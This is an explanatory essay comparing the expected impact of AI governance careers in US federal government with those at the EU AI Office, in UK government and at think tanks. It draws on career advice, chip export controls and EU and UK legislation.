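# How AI governance work outside the United States compares in impact with US government work

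## What is being compared and how impact is estimated

AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer how companies develop AI and how people use it, and the work of shaping them. Much of the field's concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. People who want to reduce the risks of these systems through policy often have to choose between a job in Washington, such as on the staff of a congressional committee or in a federal agency, and policy research abroad, in cities such as London or Brussels.

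Career advice tends to favour US government work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a social purpose, argues in *AI policy in the US government* that no other regulator is likely to matter as much for AI as the federal government, and rates work there "recommended". Its *AI safety advocacy* gives advocacy a weaker rating, "sometimes recommended". That review deals largely with American campaigns, so the gap between the two ratings reflects a view about employers and has little to do with geography.

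### Two differences in one choice

A federal job in Washington and a think-tank job in London differ in both country and type of employer. If the Washington job looks better, the reason could be that the United States has more power over AI than Britain has, or that officials anywhere have more power than researchers. The practical advice depends on the reason, because someone persuaded only of the second could stay in London and join the British civil service.

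Crossing the two differences gives four cases, and employers advertised a real job in each of them in 2026.

One example of US government work is a social scientist post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advertised the post, which involves managing partnerships with frontier AI companies and delivering technical guidelines. An example of US research and advocacy is the policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the fellowship's research track with a salary of $18,000 and a choice of Washington, London or remote work.

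The example of government work outside the United States is a Legal Officer at the AI Office in Brussels, which enforces part of the EU's AI law. According to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), the officer monitors companies' compliance, helps investigate suspected infringements, and contributes to guidelines and codes of practice. The research and advocacy example comes from The Future Society's job notice *AI Governance Roles, European Team (Analyst / Associate / Senior Associate)* (2026), for posts in Brussels or elsewhere in the EU that combine policy research with advisory and advocacy work.

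| | Government | Research and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Partnerships manager, CAISI | IAPS policy fellow, Washington |
| Elsewhere | Legal Officer, EU AI Office, Brussels | Associate, The Future Society, Brussels |

The table's rows separate jobs by country, and its columns separate them by kind of employer. The usual comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it mixes differences in country with differences in employer.

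The IAPS fellowship best isolates the effect of country, because a fellow can take the same programme with the same employer in either Washington or London. The two government jobs are less comparable. Companies work with CAISI voluntarily, so the CAISI manager has to keep them willing, whereas the AI Office can fine companies and the Brussels lawyer can investigate them. Any difference in impact between these two jobs partly reflects the agencies' legal powers, though legal powers are also a large part of how countries differ.

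A job's location also need not match its audience. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, opened a London office in 2025 and planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A researcher in London may spend the year writing for American officials, and that work may add to the value of US policy work instead of competing with it. The table sorts jobs, but people move between the four cases, so a career may span several cells. In 2025, for example, alumni of GovAI's programmes went on to the US Senate and to the British government's AI institute.

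### The institutions

"US government work" here means mainly federal work. States also regulate AI. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier companies to be open about their safety practices. State jobs are also generally easier to get than federal ones. But Congress can override (preempt) state laws, and 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* judges that federal policy usually has the higher ceiling for impact.

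Congress passes federal laws, sets the budget and oversees the agencies. Its members rely on personal staff, who cover many subjects, and on committee staff, who do more of the detailed work on bills.

The White House offices have about 2,000 staff, who help carry out the president's agenda and steer the much larger federal agencies. The main offices for AI are the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president; the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and regulations; and the National Security Council. In October 2026, President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported, and made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar.

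CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though career guides still use the old name. Leading companies voluntarily let it evaluate their most capable models before release, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration has also been moving it closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to the White House science director and the National Cyber Director.

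The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states negotiate, and spends the EU budget. Its AI Office, set up in 2024, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can demand information, order corrective action and impose fines. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

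The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests and researches advanced models for the British government. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

### Expected impact as a product

The expected impact of a choice is the average of the good it would do across its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. If outcome *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and does an amount of good *v<sub>i</sub>*, the expected impact is the sum of all the terms *p<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. Nobody can list the outcomes of a career in this way. *A framework for comparing global problems* deals with the same difficulty by splitting the expected good from a year of labour, or from a dollar, into parts that one can estimate separately and then multiply. A simple version for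 jobs is:

*expected impact = chance of getting the role × stakes × influence × counterfactual difference − expected harm*

Citizenship rules can reduce some people's chance of getting the role to zero, which makes the whole product zero. For everyone else, 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* suggests starting from the base rate, the typical odds of success for people who try that path, and then adjusting for evidence about the particular person, giving stronger evidence more weight.

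The stakes of a role are the difference in value between making the decisions it touches well and making them badly. A role at a famous institution can have low stakes if the institution makes few decisions about advanced AI, or if it makes the important ones before the person arrives or after they leave. Policy often changes during policy windows, which are short periods when a previously blocked measure can pass, so the stakes of a role depend heavily on whether one opens.

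Influence is the share of those stakes that the holder of the role can shift. Some of it comes from formal powers, such as control over money or rules. The rest is informal. A White House office cannot make laws and a think tank cannot compel anyone, but both can sway people who have formal powers. Influence is often hard to see from outside. Federal employees interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) said they were seldom responsible for remarkably good things. They thought they had more often stopped an unintentionally harmful policy, a kind of success that leaves almost no trace.

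The counterfactual difference is what changes because this person holds the job instead of whoever would otherwise have held it. The factor is zero if the other candidate would have pushed the same decisions just as far in the same direction, however powerful the job. It is one if that candidate would have left those decisions alone, and it can exceed one if they would have done damage. In *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a post from February 2026, current and former Commission officials argue that this factor is high in government because the person displaced would probably have very different values. ("EAs" are effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.) One commenter objected that the Commission's health and environment departments have had many idealistic staff for decades. The objection has some force for those departments,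 but it is unclear whether it applies to the AI Office. The factor is even harder to judge in advocacy, because several groups usually work on the same bill and each claims part of the credit.

Expected harm is the damage a person might do in the role, weighted by its probability, including the probability of getting the role. 80,000 Hours gives examples for US government work: tying AI safety to one political camp, spreading the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, and suppressing technology that would have done great good. Harm tends to be largest where stakes and influence are largest, and a bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. Expected harm therefore deserves closer scrutiny when a role scores high on the first part of the formula.

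### Why the product is not a measurement

There is no agreed unit for measuring the stakes of a decision about AI, and the other factors are guesses. Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, but the comparable margin is still about ninefold in either direction. For risky options, 80,000 Hours recommends giving each factor a range, from the worst realistic case to the best, instead of a single score.

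Influence alone is similarly hard to quantify. In a 2019 article, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of officials at each level and got about $700,000 a year for an average federal employee and $425 million for a political appointee. 80,000 Hours warns that these figures involve heavy double counting, because the same dollar is counted for the official, the official's manager and the appointee above them. Budget figures also miss some of the most important acts in AI policy, such as negotiating an agreement between countries, because these acts would cost very little.

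The factors also depend on one another. Posts close to high-stakes decisions attract strong applicants, which lowers both each applicant's chance of getting the post and the difference each would make in it. The formula covers only one role at a time. It omits career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials that make later roles easier to get or more influential) and whatever a rejected applicant would do instead.

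Splitting impact into four factors shows where two people disagree. Harm aside, a choice between jobs depends only on the ratios between their factors. Someone who believes that the stakes in Washington are ten times those in Brussels should still choose Brussels if the product of the other three factors is more than ten times higher there. People who disagree about which city is better can then discuss particular factors, and there is evidence about some of these, such as eligibility rules or legal powers.

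### Averages and individual options

Most claims about the value of working in a given government describe an average over the people who work there or try to. A person's expected impact is an average over that person's own possible outcomes. The two can differ widely because a few posts account for much of the total impact. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by officials, says that most Commission jobs have fairly low impact, while in a few an official has near-exclusive say over whole chapters of a legislative proposal. In their experience, the difference depends little on seniority and mostly on the unit, the small division in which a person works, and outsiders find it hard to tell which units matter.

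Impact is also lopsided in the United States. In a 2019 article, 80,000 Hours recommended US AI policy careers while expecting the median person in them to have little social impact. To have a large impact, a person has to be in the right office at the right time and see the right thing to do, and AI development has to contain turning points that policy can affect. The article put a typical entrant's chance of reaching a senior role at about 10%, and reasoned that filling 20 senior posts would take perhaps 200 people. That is a sensible way to plan for a field, but what matters most to one of the 200 is whether their own chance is nearer 1% or 40%, which the average doesn't show. Think tanks' impact is similarly lopsided. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, said that if the test is getting policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the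 time".

Personal fit, meaning how well someone's skills, nationality, network and temperament suit a role, widens the gap further. In 80,000 Hours' framework, it roughly multiplies the role's impact, so someone who is twice as good at a job does about twice as much good in it. A Polish lawyer with three years of experience in competition investigations could apply for the AI Office post, and the Commission was particularly encouraging Poles to apply. She could not work at CAISI, which employs only US citizens. An American lawyer could not take the AI Office post, and none of CAISI's teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

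## The case for putting US federal government work first

80,000 Hours has made the fullest case for ranking US government work first, in a 2019 article (revised in 2023), a November 2025 guide to US institutions and a 2026 career review. It first argues that the stakes are high because the US government has legal authority over the leading AI companies and over much of the supply of chips they need. It then gives reasons to think that one person inside the government can influence how officials use that authority.

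### Authority over the companies

A government has the most power to regulate companies whose headquarters, staff and computers are within its borders. The 2026 review by 80,000 Hours lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies under US jurisdiction. DeepMind has its head office in London, so British law also applies to it, but its parent company is American. Foreign governments influence such companies mainly by controlling access to their markets, which matters most once the companies have something to sell. US law can also apply while a company is still training a model or using it only internally. This difference matters a lot if the worst dangers appear before release, for example when a company uses an unreleased model to build a stronger one, or when someone steals a model.

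Federal officials have tools besides regulation. They can change taxes, bring antitrust cases and make companies put government contracts first, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in its 2019 article. They also spend more than $6 trillion a year. In its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours advises readers to start with the danger that worries them most and then look for a tool that fits. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might work on liability rules, which make companies pay for serious harm their systems cause. Someone who fears that AI systems will take over might work on compulsory safety tests before deployment.

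Authority matters only if officials use it, so this part of the case depends on what Congress and the president are willing to do. They have already done a good deal on chips.

### How US chip controls reach other countries

Export controls limit which goods and technology companies may sell or supply abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on AI chips. Most of these chips come from outside the United States. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

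US export controls cover these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to certain goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or with factory equipment derived from it. Advanced chipmakers depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so a chip can need a US licence even if it goes straight from Taiwan to its buyer.

The controls also cover re-exports to another country and transfers within one after a chip's first sale. They depend on the buyer as well as the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still stood. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip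 License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the requirement applies wherever the company operates. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

That left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre without ever owning one. The government addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppose a Japanese data-centre operator orders Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips and plans to rent computing power to a Chinese AI company:

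- A seller who knows of the plan needs a US licence if the Chinese company would get a "significant" amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Spreading the work over several sites does not help, because linked data centres count as one.
- Putting the chips into a Japanese-made server does not help either. US controls often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this rule has no such minimum.
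- If the operator finds its Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, the operator needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for American-owned buyers, subject to reporting duties. The Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

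An official in Washington who helps set a threshold like this one affects what data centres in Japan or Brazil may do. Few officials elsewhere have comparable reach, though some other countries control important steps in chip making. But only a few offices hold this power, and they aren't always the obvious ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so someone who had joined the Bureau to shape chip policy may have had little say in it.

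Enforcement is imperfect too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of large-scale smuggling, though trade records alone cannot prove it.

Controls can also be short-lived. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule formally removed it.

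The controls are meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies and do not require any American company to test or secure a model. They are strong evidence that the US government can exert power abroad, but weaker evidence that it will use that power to make frontier AI safer.

### Where the computing power is

Control over chips matters more if most of them are also in the United States, where the government can regulate their use directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated that in May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters. China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France had very little.

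The American share of new capacity has since grown. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, summarizes an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis based mainly on customs records. Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of computing power but 18% of the chips, because it relies more on weaker chips.

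The distribution of AI computing power differs by owner and by location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The European Policy Innovation Council's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) puts the EU's AI computing capacity at 7% of the American level, or about 5% of the world's total if the United States has three-quarters of it.

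These shares support the claim that the US government could control more of AI's physical infrastructure than any other government. They are less useful for judging Europe's power over American companies, because the EU can regulate models sold to Europeans wherever the chips are.

### Carrying out policy

The case also rests on what one person can do inside the government. Research organisations and advocacy groups produce many policy ideas, but 80,000 Hours argues in the 2026 review that carrying them out is often the tighter bottleneck. That work includes getting the details right, persuading other agencies and drafting language that survives a challenge in court.

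The review illustrates this with the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs, while illegally made fentanyl was causing the increase. The example shows that a popular law can fail to achieve its aim, but it is a doubtful case of failed implementation. Officials could have carried out the laws perfectly and still missed most of the fentanyl, because Congress had written them for an earlier form of the problem.

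The chip rule is a better example. It would restrict remote access, but most of its effect depends on details such as the size of the threshold and the definition of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster identified those two details as points for companies to challenge during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. If companies persuade officials to raise the threshold tenfold, the rule would lose much of its force. An official who understands how developers train large models could tell which requests are reasonable.

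The bottleneck argument has some independent support. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a report by Dickens commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organisations. One of its main findings was that too few people work on advocacy to get policies implemented. But advocates can do that work from outside government, so the finding supports a focus on implementation more than it supports taking a government job.

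### Junior staff and crises

Elected officials have to cover many subjects, so they rely on specialists. 80,000 Hours argues that these specialists shape officials' priorities and strategy as well as providing technical details, so the case for federal work extends to junior people. Most jobs in Congress require few formal credentials, and staff often take charge of a wide range of subjects early on. According to 80,000 Hours' 2025 guide, a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

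That path is narrower than the general claim about junior staff suggests, and the claim fits congressional staff best. Even in Congress, the same guide warns, interns spend much of their time answering phones. For the executive agencies, 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior post from there usually takes a long time.

The evidence for individual influence comes largely from people who say they had it. When 80,000 Hours announced the 2019 article, it said it had spoken to three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staff, and several outside advisers and other experts. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could name a large positive effect of their work, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or saving Americans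 hundreds of millions. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories. The interviews make it plausible that individuals sometimes matter a great deal, but they can't show how often.

Another advantage is speed, chiefly in the White House. 80,000 Hours argues that it is one of the few places in the US government that could respond to an AI emergency within hours. President Bush ordered a freeze on terrorist groups' assets 12 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, while Congress took about a month and a half to pass the PATRIOT Act. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and negotiated with the Soviet leader over 13 days without a debate in Congress.

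Presidents and prime ministers elsewhere can also act quickly, but the White House has authority over the leading AI companies as well, so its advisers could matter enormously in a crisis that starts inside one of them. But few people can plan on being one of those advisers. Most White House staff arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank, and an adviser would have to be in the job when the crisis came.

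### How the ranking became conventional wisdom

The 2019 article from 80,000 Hours addressed Americans and made no detailed comparison with other countries. When a reader asked about similar work in the EU, 80,000 Hours replied that it was also likely to be valuable, but that few if any of the top AI companies were based there. It added that British citizens might do better to focus on British policy.

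In the 2023 revision, 80,000 Hours generally recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in the US government. It reasoned that the companies mattered more to AI development at that point, that each senior person there had more influence, and that moving into government later would be fairly easy. It still suggested that people who were not US citizens consider US policy work, especially if they might become citizens, alongside options such as the British civil service.

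A stronger version of this argument was circulating by around the end of 2023. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant said the conventional wisdom was that the United States had enough leverage over AI to make a policy career in Washington more valuable even for Europeans. This is one person's impression of opinion in a small community, but the person who replied did not dispute it.

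The participant questioned the conventional wisdom because the EU's AI Act had come to include rules for advanced general-purpose models. France and Germany had tried to remove these rules in November 2023, but a compromise the next month kept them and put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous systems. The other participant thought the Act strengthened the case for US work, since its nearly settled text left less to influence in Brussels while American policy was still open. The first answered that the Act left many important details to standard-setting organisations and national authorities.

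This disagreement depends on whether one person can do more before a law passes or while officials work out what it requires. If implementation is the bigger bottleneck, as 80,000 Hours now argues, then work in Brussels became more valuable when the AI Act passed. So one of the main arguments for US government work also supports working for any government with a serious AI law to implement.

There appears to be no published estimate of the gap in impact between AI governance work in the United States and in other countries. The budget figures from 80,000 Hours compare American officials only with one another. The United States has about 14 times the EU's computing capacity, but that ratio is a poor measure of what is at stake, because it leaves out the EU's power over its own market and the possibility that Washington will not act. Putting US work first is a judgement, and those who make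 it have not said whether they mean that the US option is twice as good or a hundred times as good.

### Whether the risks lower the average

80,000 Hours warns that US government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other careers in AI governance. It adds that many posts tie people to one party and that turnover is high. These risks can lower the average impact of the work as well as make it more variable, so they can matter even to someone who cares only about expected impact.

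A simple model shows how harm does this. Let *p* be the probability that an official pushes a decision in a better direction than whoever would otherwise hold the post, and let *v* be the good that such a push does. If a push in the wrong direction does *k* times as much damage, then:

*expected impact = v × [p − k(1 − p)]*

When mistakes and successes are equally large (*k* = 1), the official does good on average if *p* is above one half. When mistakes are twice as large (*k* = 2), *p* has to be above two-thirds. Mistakes may well be larger in government, because a harmful policy is hard to reverse.

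Suppose a Washington post has ten times as much at stake as a research job in London (*v* is 10 instead of 1), with *k* = 2 in Washington and *k* = 1 in London. Someone who is right 70% of the time then has an expected impact of 1.0 in Washington and 0.4 in London, so Washington is only two and a half times better. At 65%, the figures are −0.5 and 0.3. Washington is the better choice only for people who are right more than about 68% of the time. These numbers are invented, but in cases like this a modest difference in judgement can determine which job has the higher expected impact, and few people know their own *p* that precisely.

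The result is different if the alternative is a government job abroad. Bad policies are hard to reverse in Brussels too, so *k* is probably similar there. For someone with the same *p* in both places, the job with more at stake is better whenever *p* is high enough for the work to do more good than harm on average. The risk of harm is therefore a stronger reason to choose research over government than to choose Brussels over Washington.

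Some of the harm depends on which policies are right. 80,000 Hours notes that certain kinds of government involvement could intensify a race in which developers neglect safety. Someone who believes that chip controls push China to race harder would consider skilful work on them harmful. More experience in government would make an official better at carrying out the controls, but it would not settle whether they have this effect.

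An official can also harm colleagues. If one official's conduct links AI safety to a single party or a small community, people who had nothing to do with it may lose access. It's easy to leave this harm out of an estimate of one's own impact, but it lowers the average for the field. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could do great damage where possible, build expertise, learn from others in the field, and take on projects that match their abilities. Following this advice should raise *p*, though nobody has measured by how much.

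Party ties lower a person's average influence because that influence depends on who wins elections. Congressional jobs are almost always partisan, and even a past donation can close off posts with the other party. Suppose a staff member's party is in power half the time, and they have a fifth as much influence when it is out of power. Their average influence is then 60% of what an estimate based only on years in power would suggest. Influence also varies more from one career to another, because some people reach their most influential post just as their party loses. For the field as a whole, these swings partly cancel out if some people work with each party.

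Turnover both weakens and strengthens the case for federal work. People who keep changing offices have to rebuild relationships, and long hours wear many of them out, so they achieve less in a year. But departures also create vacancies, which improve an applicant's chances and help explain why congressional staff can rise so fast. Turnover probably does the most harm to policies that take years to carry out. A White House political appointment ends with the administration at the latest, and often much sooner. The appointees who worked on the AI Diffusion Rule left office within days of its publication, and their successors never enforced it.

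## The case for working in governments outside the United States

Turnover is less of a problem at the European Commission. Most of its staff are civil servants for life, so an official who helps draft a law can still be there when companies have to comply with it. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by current and former officials, begins with the reach of EU law. The EU makes binding rules for 450 million people, and the paper describes its AI Act as still the only comprehensive AI law in any major jurisdiction. Any company that offers a frontier model in the EU has duties under the Act, wherever the company is based.

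### Discretion over technical detail

The officials argue that even fairly junior colleagues can make very influential decisions, as long as the subject isn't openly political. Commissioners and ministers fight over whether to have a law and whom it should cover, but they often leave the technical content to staff. The officials give the example of deciding which kinds of evaluation frontier AI companies have to run. If a company must assess whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, somebody has to decide whether the company can test the model itself or must give it to outside experts with the safeguards switched off. The two tests could give very different results, and few ministers will have a view on which is better.

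Some officials also largely decide how to spend tens of millions of euros a year, and in a few areas hundreds of millions. One commenter in Brussels had heard of people with less than four years at the Commission deciding how to distribute millions in development aid.

This freedom ends when a subject becomes political. In 2023 the Commission was close to proposing a major reform of farm animal welfare, including a ban on cages for about 300 million animals. It dropped the plan after mass protests by farmers, and the technical work behind it went unused. The Commission could also drop rules for frontier AI if companies or large member states opposed them strongly enough. The evidence for discretion also has the same weakness as 80,000 Hours' interviews in Washington, since it comes mostly from people describing the importance of their own work.

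People can also influence EU policy from outside the Commission. National ministers and diplomats negotiate EU laws in the Council, so a civil servant in Berlin or Warsaw can affect those laws as well as their own country's policy. The officials think political jobs, such as assistant to a member, usually offer the most influence in the European Parliament.

### Why the choice of post matters so much

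The officials call impact within the Commission "very heavy-tailed", meaning that a few units matter far more than the rest. If they are right, an applicant who chooses a unit carefully could have much more impact than someone in an average job there.

A Pareto distribution, the usual model behind the "80/20 rule", shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of posts produce 80% of the impact. The average impact of the best fraction *q* of posts is then:

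*average of the best fraction q = average of all posts × q<sup>−0.86</sup>*

For the best tenth of posts (*q* = 0.1), the multiplier is about seven, while the median post has only a quarter of the average impact. If impact followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of a fifth of the average, the best tenth would be only about 35% better than average, and choosing carefully would matter much less.

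Under the 80/20 assumption, someone in the top 10% of Brussels posts does more good than someone in an average Washington post, unless the Washington average is more than seven times the Brussels average. Someone with a 50% chance of getting one of those top posts, who otherwise ends up in a random Brussels post, can still expect to do about four times as much good as the Brussels average.

Some jobs in Washington also have far more impact than most, so choosing well multiplies a person's impact there by the same amount. Someone who could choose equally well in both cities would have more impact in the one where the average job has more. The argument favors Brussels for people who can choose better there, such as an EU citizen who knows which units handle which files but would have to take whatever job she could get in Washington.

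The officials think choosing well is feasible. The most influential units are often no harder to join than others, because most applicants are looking for something else. The officials strongly recommend talking to people inside the Commission first to find out which units these are. A bad choice can be hard to undo, because although staff can change policy areas fairly easily in theory, in practice their first unit tends to shape their later roles.

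### Britain's legal reach over Google DeepMind

Britain has a smaller market than the EU, but it has a frontier developer. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the most advanced models mostly come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is the main exception because its head office is in London.

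Parliament could therefore regulate how DeepMind works as well as what it sells. It could require the company to report dangerous incidents, protect whistleblowers, and restrict how the company uses a model internally before release. The committee lists the lack of such rules as one of ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. Controls on internal use could be especially valuable if the worst dangers appear before release.

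This power has limits. A British law tied to the place of training might miss DeepMind's models if the company trains them in foreign data centres. When the photo agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Parliament could avoid this problem by placing duties on the company and its managers. But Google could respond by moving sensitive work to California, which limits how much Britain can demand.

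### Where British legislation stands

In early December 2026, Britain still had no law specifically governing frontier AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release because companies agree to it, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to the next model.

Ministers have given mixed signals about changing this. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee's chair in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, he argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, called this an overstatement. Developers may train on material they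 own or license, and those who copy without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit from the owners.

The government then turned to a bill already before Parliament. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover the risk of losing control of AI systems, for instance through reports of near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) gave a more dramatic reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that a new clause would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the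 world.

The UK government does not want a general law on frontier AI, whatever the clause allows. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected one in a BBC interview on 6 December and also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the government would rather seek common rules through its 2027 G20 presidency.

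Reynolds's concern is more serious for American companies, which could delay a British release and lose little, than for DeepMind, which has its head office and many of its staff in Britain. Still, his position means that a civil servant in London has no frontier AI law to enforce and may not get one soon. The best opportunity is probably the cyber bill. If it passes with the amendment, officials will have to decide what counts as an AI incident, who must report it and how quickly. The value of taking a British post to work on regulation depends on Parliament creating strong powers, whereas the AI Office in Brussels already has some.

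### Four objections to working in the EU

Effective altruists argued about Europe's importance for years before the AI Act became law. Aird's *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* lists 14 pieces on this or closely related questions, nine of them from 2022, when the Act was still a draft. The most systematic is *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (Nicolas, 2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Nicolas thought the EU mattered but tried to state the opposing arguments as strongly as he could. Four of those arguments concern the choice between Brussels and Washington, and some have held up better than others.

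One objection is that the EU is not an AI power. Only 10 of the 74 AGI projects in a survey Nicolas cited were in the EU, and they were far from the best funded. If a government's influence over a technology depends on its share of the industry, the EU has little. This is a good reason to doubt that European research funding will shape frontier AI, but a weaker objection to regulation, which has force because companies want access to the European market. The whole industry also needs the Dutch company ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. Nicolas doubted that the EU would use this as leverage, given its commitment to open trade and its internal divisions. National governments issue export licences in the EU, so the person with the most influence over ASML's sales may be a Dutch government official.

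The objection that the EU is weak in military matters is harder to answer. The EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon, the National Security Agency or the US defence research agency DARPA, any of which might host a secret AGI project. Nicolas called this a structural problem and expected no meaningful change within ten years. European civilian standards might spread to military laboratories, but he knew of no precedent. The objection applies less to work in national governments, since countries such as Britain and France have their own armed forces and intelligence services. It also matters less while private companies build the leading systems.

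The third objection is that EU laws will come too late. Nicolas thought this argument was especially strong if AGI was less than about five years away, because a law needs time to take effect and change how companies work. A commenter added that governing AGI would require quick, decisive action, which he could imagine from a US president but not from the EU. Nicolas largely agreed about emergencies, because the EU has no executive orders, its member states can block many decisions, and its budget is about 1.5% of GDP, compared with about 20% for the US federal government. But he replied that the US advantage shrinks when a problem lasts longer than about six months, because lasting rules need legislation and Congress had been deadlocked for years.

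The passage of the AI Act has weakened this objection. In 2022, someone joining the Commission had to hope that the law would be in place in time. A new recruit to the AI Office can use powers that already exist, which is faster than waiting for the EU to pass another law. The objection still applies in full to plans that depend on new legislation, including most of what a British official might hope to do about frontier AI.

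The last objection is that European rules may help China reach AGI first. American AI companies earn more in Europe than Chinese ones do, so the rules may slow them more. This argument assumes that safety rules slow research and that Chinese developers would use a controllable AGI for worse ends. As Nicolas noted, it is mainly a worry if AGI turns out to be easy to control. If AGI is hard to control, slowing the leading companies could be an advantage.

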